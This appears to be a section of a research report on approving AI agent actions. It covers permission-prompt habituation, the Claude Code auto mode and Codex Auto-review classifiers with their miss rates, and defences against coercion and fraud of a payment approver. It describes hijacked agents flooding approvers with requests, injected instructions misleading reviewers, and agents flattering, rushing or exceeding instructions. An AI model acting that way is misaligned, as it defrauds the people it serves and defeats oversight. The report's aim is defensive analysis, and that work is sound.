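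CISA thinks people accept such requests by accident, to stop the notifications, or because they assume one of them is genuine. The Uber contractor may have had another reason. InfoQ's *Multi-Factor Authentication Fatigue Key Factor in Uber Breach* reports that the hacker told a security researcher about posing as Uber's IT staff on WhatsApp and telling the contractor that the notifications would stop only if the contractor accepted one. Uber's own account doesn't mention this. If the story is true, someone talked both victims into accepting, so neither break-in is a clear example of inattention.

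### How often people accept a stranger's request

Better evidence comes from Duo, Cisco's login approval product. Cisco Talos published figures on 15,000 attacks that Duo's researchers catalogued between June 2023 and May 2024. In each, someone who had a user's password sent approval requests to that user's device. Users accepted a request in 5% of the attacks and ignored or reported most of the others.

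Most people who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. In the United States, the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people are logging in for the day. "MFA fatigue" therefore seems a poor name for much of this. Someone who accepts the second request of the morning is unlikely to be worn out and has probably mistaken the attacker's login for their own.

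A 5% acceptance rate is low for one employee but high for a company. Suppose an attacker has the passwords of $k$ employees, and each would accept with probability $p$, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one accepts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 0.05, an attacker with 14 passwords has about an even chance of getting in, and one with 50 has a 92% chance. Microsoft counted about 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024). In the first quarter of 2024, users accepting fraudulent requests was the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Talos's response team handled.

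Newer figures show what attackers target, but not how often people accept. Cisco Talos' *You have to invite them in* reports that in 2025 nearly a third of "MFA spray" attacks targeted the systems that manage identities and access. Fraudulent device registrations, the step that Cisco's attacker took after the employee's tap, rose by 178%. The 5% figure is more than two years old, and companies have had time to change their prompts.

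### Number matching

One such change is number matching, which CISA recommends to companies that can't yet adopt a phishing-resistant method. Each request has a different number, which the user copies from the login screen to their phone. NIST's rules also allow this method.

Number matching stops people from approving a login by reflex because they must enter a number shown on the attacker's screen. An employee whose phone buzzes at one in the morning can't approve the login just to stop the buzzing, and sending a hundred more requests doesn't help the attacker.

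Number matching doesn't stop an attacker who phones the employee, claims to be from IT support, reads out the number and asks the employee to type it in. The employee acts more deliberately than someone who taps a button, but still approves the attacker's login. CISA therefore treats number matching as a stopgap, weaker than phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys, which have no number for a caller to read out.

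CISA gave no figures for how much number matching reduces mistaken approvals, and neither did Talos when it recommended the method in 2024. The argument that it stops people from approving requests by reflex is strong enough to accept without figures. How much it helps overall depends on how many attackers call users and tell them which number to enter, which these sources don't report.

Number matching would protect less against a hijacked agent than against a stranger. The manager is sitting at the computer where the agent is working, so she can copy the number to her phone without looking at the payment. Having her enter the supplier's account number would be more useful, as in "what you enter is what you sign", because her entry would have to match the payment.

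### Getting used to the question

People who see the same kind of request many times, with no bad result, tend to pay less attention to the next one. Psychologists call this habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study of it by Vance and colleagues, which used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to track how people reacted to security warnings over time. Repeated exposure can reduce attention to a warning even though the danger it describes stays the same.

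Salerno and colleagues looked for the same thing among people who use AI agents at work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, the same share said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another complained that an agent is no faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

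People probably overstate how careful they are in such a survey. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Most also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). If that is right, the manager may carefully read a request to pay a new supplier but skim the request for a tenth payment to a familiar one.

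*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how people reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. Pull requests are proposed changes to a project's code that wait for a reviewer. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. People approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth. Over the same span, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

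Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, although they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. They point out that the proposed changes did not get smaller, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. They also found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. In their view, reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely as before.

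These arguments are weaker than they look because the agents' code may have improved. If it had, and the human programmers' code hadn't, approvals would have risen only for the agents. Reviewers usually comment to point out a fault or raise a doubt, so better code would get more approvals and fewer comments, however closely they read it. Telling whether reviewers have stopped reading or are finding less to object to would require a measure of code quality, which the data don't include.

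### The test with 1,053 people

An experiment can show whether people approve requests without reading them by planting a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default in Claude Code.

The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own code or projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

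The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, an AI model that reviews each action before it runs, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

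| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column for allowed commands shows what people would have added to the check. The check missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of them, about 5%. If every command had needed approval from both the check and a person, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

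People blocked 137 of the 937 commands that the check caught, or nearly 15%, a higher rate than for the 116 it missed. At that rate, they would have blocked about 17 of the 116. The difference between that and the number they actually blocked is probably too large to be due to chance. Presumably some commands look harmless to both people and software, so a second reviewer is least useful on the commands that the first one misses.

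The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before the dangerous one appeared.

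But fatigue is the smaller part of the problem. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. If all testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have refused about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%.

By contrast, people accepted only 5% of the login attacks. The two figures measure different things, but the most likely reason for the gap is that an employee who isn't logging in has no reason to expect a login prompt. The testers had been approving an agent's commands all session, and the dangerous one appeared in the same box as the others. Anyone can also answer a login prompt ("is this you?"), while judging a command takes some skill. The finance manager's position is closer to the testers', because she expects the agent to ask about payments.

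#### The setting and Anthropic's interest

The testers had nothing to lose, and they might reasonably have thought that a destructive command couldn't do much damage in a practice environment. Developers whose own files are at stake would probably read more closely. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew somebody was watching. These effects are hard to weigh against each other, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what developers do at work. The comparison between early and late prompts is more reliable because both were shown in the same artificial setting.

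Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, was justifying a change to the product, and reports that customers on its team and enterprise plans who use the automated check ship about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes the result somewhat more credible. But the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they were the kind the check recognizes best. It also doesn't give the number of harmless commands the check blocked in the same test, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

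In a second comparison, Anthropic looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so those who approved manually may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

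#### People who did better

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions, and they blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

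The requests were in plain language, supervising was the participants' only job, and more than a third of the actions deserved a second look. A manager who approves payments between meetings, when almost all the payments are genuine, has none of these advantages. The 59.6% may understate how much people noticed, because they might have welcomed some of the excessive actions. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

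Yan's other two groups saw fewer prompts but were no more careful. One answered 10 prompts and approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered all 18. The other had set rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. The 66.8% isn't a fair comparison, because the rules had already blocked some actions and Yan recruited part of the group later, without random assignment. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Still, the results don't support the idea that people will read prompts just because they see fewer of them.

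### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people read plans but approve prompts without reading them.

The experiment makes that explanation plausible, but there are others. Most commands are routine, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people read requests unless we know how many should have been refused.

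A plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan that contains at least one such step. By the formula used for the employees and their passwords, the user would reject 39% of plans with 16 independent steps, even if they paid the same attention to plans as to individual steps.

Refusing a plan can also mean something different from refusing a command. A user may reject a plan and ask for a revision before any work begins just because they prefer another approach, even if they see no danger in the first. To reject a command halfway through a task, the user has to interrupt work they already agreed to.

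*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, offers some independent support for Anthropic's reading. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. If their accounts are accurate, general carelessness can't explain this. They seem to focus their checking on the code, though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace there.

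Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve without close review. Knowing the risks may not be enough to make developers review closely, or the heaviest users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Its participants came from LinkedIn, referrals and a paid research panel, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

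For the finance manager, a plan might be a list of the week's payments, shown on Monday morning. She could compare the list with what she expects to owe each supplier, which she can't do when the payments arrive one at a time. But if the list left out account numbers, she couldn't check them, as with a short display. She would also still need to approve the £48,000 payment separately.

### When people turn the prompts off

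Many users bypass the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. The 97% approval rate therefore excludes many actions that users had already chosen to allow without a prompt.

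For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. They judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't tell the user what would happen. At least six cases involved both.

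Reading an approval prompt doesn't always help. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains.

The 290 reports come from security researchers and from people who chose to post about a problem, so they can't show how often approvals fail. They probably undercount people who tapped Approve without reading, since few would admit that in public. Still, far more of the reports involve users who had turned off approval prompts, which suggests that inattention is only part of how users contribute to these accidents. The researchers argue that users often turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

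Salerno and colleagues warn, based on their interviews, that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference. If the manager has approved 40 payments in a row to one supplier, an agent might offer to stop asking about that supplier. But she may have approved the last 20 carelessly because she was in a hurry, and the new setting would make that lack of review permanent.

### Flooding the approver

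A hijacked agent can exploit a person's inattention. An attacker who wants to flood someone with login requests needs that person's password, but an agent is supposed to send requests and already has a trusted way to do so. The hijacked agent can repeatedly request approval for a payment to a thief, changing a detail each time, or hide that payment among 20 genuine ones.

Kodathala and colleagues could measure how many approval requests a run was allowed to raise in seven agent frameworks, and none set a limit. In five, the model produced 20 pending approvals in a single turn. Microsoft's action-bound design accepted 50 and left the company running it to set any limit.

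Their own gateway has several limits:

- it shows one pending request per session and merges identical ones
- it accepts at most six calls a minute from a session
- it allows each user at most three pending requests across all sessions
- it locks the agent out after three denials

The researchers then simulated a flood, using the approver program that sometimes overlooks details. The attack succeeded every time without limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them.

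The formula used for the stolen passwords shows why limits can't do much better. Let $p$ be the chance that the approver misses what is wrong with one request, and $k$ the number of requests the agent can make. If $p$ is 0.2, an agent with 20 attempts succeeds almost 99% of the time. A lockout after three denials cuts its chance of success to 49%, a large improvement but still about even odds. Lowering $p$ to 0.05 with the same three attempts would cut it to 14%. Once a limit is in place, most of the remaining gain has to come from making each request harder to misjudge.

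Real people might behave differently from the program. Someone who has just refused two strange payments may become suspicious and read the third very carefully, in which case the formula is too pessimistic. Or they may give in, as the Uber contractor did.

A hijacked agent could also trigger a lockout deliberately by making three absurd requests. The manager would then be unable to approve supplier payments that are due through the locked channel until somebody worked out what had happened.

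## Approving under pressure or deception

Limits on repeated requests help when the finance manager is careless. But she may read the £48,000 request closely and still approve a payment she should have refused. Somebody may have threatened her, her director may be pressing her to hurry, or somebody may have tricked her into believing that the new account belongs to the supplier.

### Threats, pressure and false stories

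One way to tell pressure from deception is to ask whether she would still approve if she knew all the facts. If a gang is holding her son until the money arrives, she would, because she already knows where it is going. If a thief's letter has deceived her, she would refuse once she learned the truth. Better information can therefore protect her from the letter but not from the gang.

Pressure from a superior is harder to classify. If a director tells an employee that she will lose her job unless a payment to a new account goes out by five o'clock, she may have doubts about the account but no time to resolve them. The bill may also be urgent, as the director says, so the company can't treat every impatient boss as an attacker.

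If a thief instead emails the same demand in the director's name, the manager feels the same pressure, but a call to the director's usual number would expose the demand as fake. Banks call this CEO fraud. The caller who reportedly posed as Uber's IT staff also combined a false identity with pressure.

The director may also be genuine and honest but have believed the thief's letter. The thief then has to deceive only the director, whose authority is enough to make the manager act. If the manager asks whether anyone has checked the account, the director may truthfully say yes, having called the number in the letter. A rule that lets the director waive the call-back would fail here even though everyone in the company is honest.

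An attacker can also invent a threat. A caller claiming to be from the bank may say that thieves are emptying the company's account and that only an immediate transfer to a "safe account" will save the money. The manager acts out of a fear that a call to the real bank would dispel.

### Why stronger authentication doesn't help

In all these cases the manager's signature is real. It comes from her phone and covers exactly the payment she saw, so a longer key or a second fingerprint would not help. Authentication can help earlier, when someone gives her an instruction. If directors had to sign payment instructions with a passkey, the thief's email would fail, but an instruction from a deceived director would still pass.

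A joint report by the EBA and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) found that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, but that fraudsters are increasingly manipulating payers. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although that was still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

In most card fraud, the thief issues the payment order, typically with stolen details. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that manipulation of the payer was the main type of bank transfer fraud in nearly every reporting country. Such manipulation made up more than half the value of fraudulent transfers, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025).

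Transfers that used strong authentication can have higher fraud rates than those that didn't, probably because banks apply it more consistently to large or risky payments.

But a valid approval may leave the victim worse off afterwards. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38% of those from card fraud. The EBA attributes the transfer figure mainly to scams that tricked people into making the payment. The manager's signature would likewise be good evidence that she agreed to pay the thief, but it wouldn't show why she agreed.

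More recent British figures separate unauthorized fraud from authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which the account holder is tricked into sending the money. APP fraud cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorized fraud cost slightly more, £343.5 million, but was spread over 1.64 million incidents, against 138,345 for APP fraud. The average loss was therefore about £2,300 per APP incident and £210 per unauthorized one.

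UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade association for British banks, has separate figures for the two scams closest to the invoice example. These are the 2025 figures for business accounts:

| Scam | Cases | Total loss | Average loss | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False invoice or changed bank details | 1,217 | £28.0m | about £23,000 | 38% |
| CEO fraud | 171 | £4.8m | about £28,000 | 23% |

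Invoice scams cost businesses more than any other kind of APP fraud. UK Finance explains that fraudulent payments are harder to spot because businesses regularly make large genuine ones. Total losses to invoice scams, including those from personal accounts, fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025.

These figures cover deception, but they cover pressure only when an impostor applies it. None of UK Finance's eight types of scam includes threats from a gang or demands from a real director. The figures also come from bank payments that people set up themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. An agent might lower the risk, because it can compare the supplier's new account with the old one every time. It might also raise the risk if the manager reads only the agent's summary and never sees the supplier's strange letter.

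### Physical threats

The clearest evidence on threats comes from cryptocurrency, where the industry calls physical coercion a "wrench attack". Olejnik explains in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that these attacks work because people who keep their own keys can move money quickly without a bank, so an attacker only has to force the owner to make the transfer.

Fortune (2025) describes the kidnapping of David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. A kidnapper can force the owner of such a device to use it, even if it is secure against hackers.

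The security firm CertiK counted 52 wrench attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier, according to The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise*. Thirty-three were in France (CertiK, 2026). Losses and ransom demands came to about $124.1 million, though victims may not have paid everything the attackers demanded.

Counts of these attacks vary by source. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* lists 72 incidents in 2025, up 75%, which implies about 41 in 2024. Jameson Lopp, an early Bitcoin user who keeps a public list, had recorded only 24 for 2024 by February 2025. Many victims probably tell nobody, so both counts are likely to be too low.

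Even if there were several times as many attacks, they would still be rare compared with the 138,345 British APP cases in the same six months. Most companies should therefore worry about deception before violence. But a finance manager becomes a more attractive target for violence if criminals know that she alone can release a very large, irreversible payment.

### Duress codes

A duress code, or panic password, is a second code that someone can enter when under threat. It appears to work normally but triggers a different action. *Session* (2020) describes a private messaging app that wipes its data when the user enters a duress code instead of the usual PIN. *ARMOR* (2026), which presents a method of protecting stored passwords, describes a possible extension in which a duress code logs the user in as usual but also raises a silent alarm. The paper doesn't evaluate this extension.

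For the £48,000 payment, the manager could enter the duress code on her phone. The screen would show the payment as approved, while the gateway held the money and alerted the company's security staff.

An attacker who knows about duress codes may demand the real one. Whether that works depends on whether the attacker can tell the codes apart. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) analyzes a simplified device with a duress password that can show false contents. Even if a government knows about this feature and compels the owner to enter a password, the owner can still enter the duress one, which also opens the device.

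A thief waiting for £48,000 can more easily check whether the money arrives. If it doesn't, the manager may still be in the room with an angry thief. The company could let the payment through and only raise the alarm, which is safer for her but gives up the money. An attacker who suspects a duress code may not believe her even when she has entered the real code.

A one-day delay on every payment to a new account would make it harder for the attacker to tell the codes apart, since the money would take a day to arrive with either. But the attacker might then hold her for the day.

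Duress codes don't protect against a false story, because the manager doesn't know she needs one. They also work poorly against pressure from a demanding director, since using one would amount to reporting her boss as a criminal.

Coercion is also hard to prove. Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016) point out in *Chill-Pass* that a dishonest employee could approve a theft and later claim to have acted under threat. They explored whether the body's responses to intensely pleasurable music could serve as a login that also detects stress. But an ordinary deadline may also stress a finance manager, so a similar check on payments could raise many false alarms.

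### A waiting period

A company could hold any payment to a new or changed account for a day after the manager approves it. This helps most against deceptions that rely on urgency. By the next morning, the manager may have reached the real director, or the buyer may have called the supplier. If nobody calls, the delay achieves little, because the supplier may not notice the missing money until the invoice is overdue.

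In a slow deception, a thief who has won someone's trust can wait out any practical delay. Victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, according to UK Finance.

A delay makes threats riskier for the attacker, who has to keep control of the victim for longer, but it also prolongs the danger to the victim. It doesn't stop a real director from repeating a demand the next day, but it at least gives the manager time to speak to someone else.

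The company also has to decide what happens when the delay ends. If the payment goes out automatically, the approver has to find the courage or the time to stop it. If the payment needs a second approval, an approver who said yes in a panic can reconsider, but she also has to approve every genuine payment twice.

British banks already use delays. In 2024 the government let them hold suspicious payments for up to a further 72 hours (Payment Expert, *UK Treasury gives banks new fraud prevention powers*, 2024). The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty and has to inform the customer (Evans and Patel, *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, 2024). Informing the customer makes sense when she has been deceived, but if a kidnapper is reading her phone, the kidnapper sees the message too.

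The best evidence on such measures is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse many victims, which gave them a stronger reason to stop scams. In the rule's first year, the monthly value of APP scams over Faster Payments, the UK's main system for quick transfers, was about 21% lower than in 2023. One firm that added holds on riskier payments lost about half as much as it had forecast.

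The evaluation can't isolate the effect of the holds because that firm also introduced new fraud detection models, clearer warnings and other controls at the same time. Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere, since UK Finance reports that losses on international payments rose by 40% in 2025.

UK Finance's total for APP fraud also rose in 2025, by 19%. Frontier Economics explains that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas the evaluation counts it when the payment is made. Some claims closed in 2025 were for investment scams that began before the new rule. This difference in timing reconciles the two sets of figures for 2025, but the evaluation's data end that September, so they can't be used to explain the further rise in 2026.

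Delaying payments makes some honest ones arrive late. The evaluation found more friction for customers, mostly on riskier payments, but little evidence of serious wider harm. A company could similarly limit disruption by delaying the £48,000 payment to the changed account and letting routine payments through.

### A second approver in another place

If a colleague in another city must also approve an action, a gang holding the manager captive needs a second victim. The colleague has to be elsewhere because one armed person can threaten two people in the same office. The colleague also has to check the request independently, since the gang can force the manager to call and say that everything is fine.

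If a director might bully staff into approving an action, the second approver should be someone whose job the director doesn't control, because two members of the same finance team may both give in.

How much a second approver helps against a false story depends on where they get their information. Suppose each approver would believe the thief's letter 30% of the time. If they judge it independently, both will believe it only 9% of the time. If the second approver checks a supplier record that has already been changed because of the letter, the chance stays close to 30%. Bybit's signers had this problem because they all relied on the same website.

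Banks sometimes provide an outside person. Firms told Frontier Economics that customers often would not reconsider a payment until specialist staff talked to them directly, which the firms call "breaking the spell". This supports the idea that someone outside the story can help, but the evidence comes from interviews and includes no success rate. The staff also talked with the customers, which a colleague who only presses Approve would not do.

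The main drawback of requiring a second approver is the time it takes that person. Payments also stop when that person is ill or traveling, and a small company may have nobody suitable except its owner.

### A limit the approver cannot lift alone

If the manager can release no more than £25,000 by herself, a thief who threatens or deceives her can take no more than that without involving somebody else. With the limit in place, she can also truthfully tell an impatient director that she can't make a larger payment alone. The limit may not protect her from a violent attacker who doesn't know about it or doesn't believe her.

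Similarly, The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2025) reports that security experts advise cryptocurrency holders to split up their funds, so that one frightened person can't hand over everything.

A thief can get around a £25,000 limit on each payment by splitting a £48,000 invoice into two for £24,000, so the limit should cover the total paid to any new account over a week or a month. It also has to be low enough to stop smaller scams. Business victims of invoice scams made 2,092 payments in 2025, averaging about £13,400, and a £25,000 limit would not stop a payment of that size.

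A lower limit sends more of the genuine payments to a second person, who may stop reading them. The limit does little to protect the manager if the agent can raise it, or if she can raise it with the same passkey.

### A way to cancel

People often realize soon after approving a payment that something was wrong, but by then the money may be gone. Frontier Economics found that sending banks recovered 16% of the value of the scam claims that qualified for reimbursement, and recovered some or all of the money in 28% of them. Banks often reimburse victims themselves, but the reimbursement rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000, so a company large enough to employ a finance manager may have to bear the loss.

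The manager therefore has to cancel during the waiting period, before the money leaves. Being able to cancel helps her if she was deceived and learns the truth that evening, or if she was threatened and gets free in time. If her director is pressuring her, she may not dare to cancel, because the director will see that the payment didn't go out.

The company can let other people cancel too. The buyer who knows the supplier might not be allowed to approve the £48,000 payment but could safely be allowed to stop it. A mistaken cancellation usually just delays a payment, whereas a mistaken approval can cost the whole sum. An attacker could use the button to block genuine payments, so the company should record who pressed it and let someone else review the decision.

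### An agent that hurries or flatters

The agent can also pressure the manager. It might write, "You always spot problems quickly, and this is the last payment holding up the order. Shall I send it before five?" Here the agent flatters her, gives her a deadline and leaves out the new account.

An agent can do this without being hijacked. If the thief's letter includes a five o'clock payment deadline, the agent may repeat it in its summary. The manager might distrust an urgent demand from a stranger, but now she reads it in the calm wording of a tool she uses every day.

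Two earlier experiments studied a related problem, misleading reasons for approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiment, a simulated approver relied on the agent's explanation. In Aviv and colleagues' camera purchase, the approval screen made a higher limit seem justified. Neither experiment measured how real people respond to being rushed or praised. A direct test would show people the same accurate payment details, vary only the agent's tone, and count both the bad payments they approved and the good ones they refused.

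A company doesn't need to wait for that test to take the agent's prose out of the request. Software can fill in a fixed form and show where any deadline came from:

```
Invoice due:        30 June
"Pay by 5 pm":      supplier's email, 12 June
Sender confirmed:   NO
```

The agent could still try to persuade her in the chat window before the form reaches her phone. It therefore shouldn't be able to shorten the waiting period, however urgent it says the payment is.

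## Approvals given or relayed by another AI

Some companies let a second AI model approve or deny the agent's requests. Fatigue and fear of losing a job don't affect its decisions. But an attacker can still deceive it, and it may lack information about what the person it stands in for wants.

An AI may also relay an approval that a person has supposedly given. When an automated approver allows the £48,000 payment, the company has chosen to let software decide. But if the agent reports that "the finance manager has approved this", the decision should be hers, and the recipient has only the agent's word that she made it.

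### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's automated approver, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans a week later.

An earlier version, which Anthropic has described in detail, handled actions in three ways:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, ran at once. So did anything the user had allowed with a narrow rule.
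- Edits to files inside the project also ran at once, because the user could review them later.
- Everything else went to a classifier, an AI model that allowed or blocked the action. This included shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second check could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

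In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions.

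The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue for its action, and tool results because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. This works well for a command that sends passwords to a stranger's server, which is wrong whatever prompted it. It works less well for the invoice, because the classifier would read "pay the supplier bills due this week" and a call with an account number. Without the supplier's record or the letter, it would have no obvious way to tell that the account was new.

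When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want one of these must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can also add their own prohibitions. A ban on payments to new accounts would presumably catch the invoice if the classifier could see which accounts were new.

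### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. It counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale, roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. The sessions were from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

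These percentages depend on what the safety systems flag as well as on how much harm occurs. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode were seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all 10. If the systems flagged 159 of every 10,000 sessions in manual mode and 417 in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode lets tasks run longer, which could give the systems more to flag. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in either mode, so the result is encouraging but can't show how much safer auto mode is.

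### OpenAI's equivalent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but can't reach the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second Codex agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds another way to continue after four of the refusals and asks the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have to answer all 720 requests.

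The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, but OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The team warns that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and won't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and its tool results. It might therefore see the letter about the supplier's new bank and detect the change, but the letter could also lead it to treat the change as genuine. Anthropic's design avoids that risk by giving the classifier less information.

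Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 scenarios in which an attacker had hidden instructions in something the agent read. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

However, the two approvers were tested with different agents. With no approver, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, whereas Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. The test is stronger evidence of how the agents differ than of which approver is better. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

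### What the approver reads

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much an automated approver's decisions depend on the information it receives. They gave 15 models from nine companies the user's task and asked them to judge 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description, and 98% when they read a trusted display.

In the example of the email with a hidden blind copy, all 15 models approved the request when shown the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when shown the trusted display. A more capable model wouldn't have done better with the description, because it gave no hint of the extra recipient. One harmful request had exactly the same description as a harmless one.

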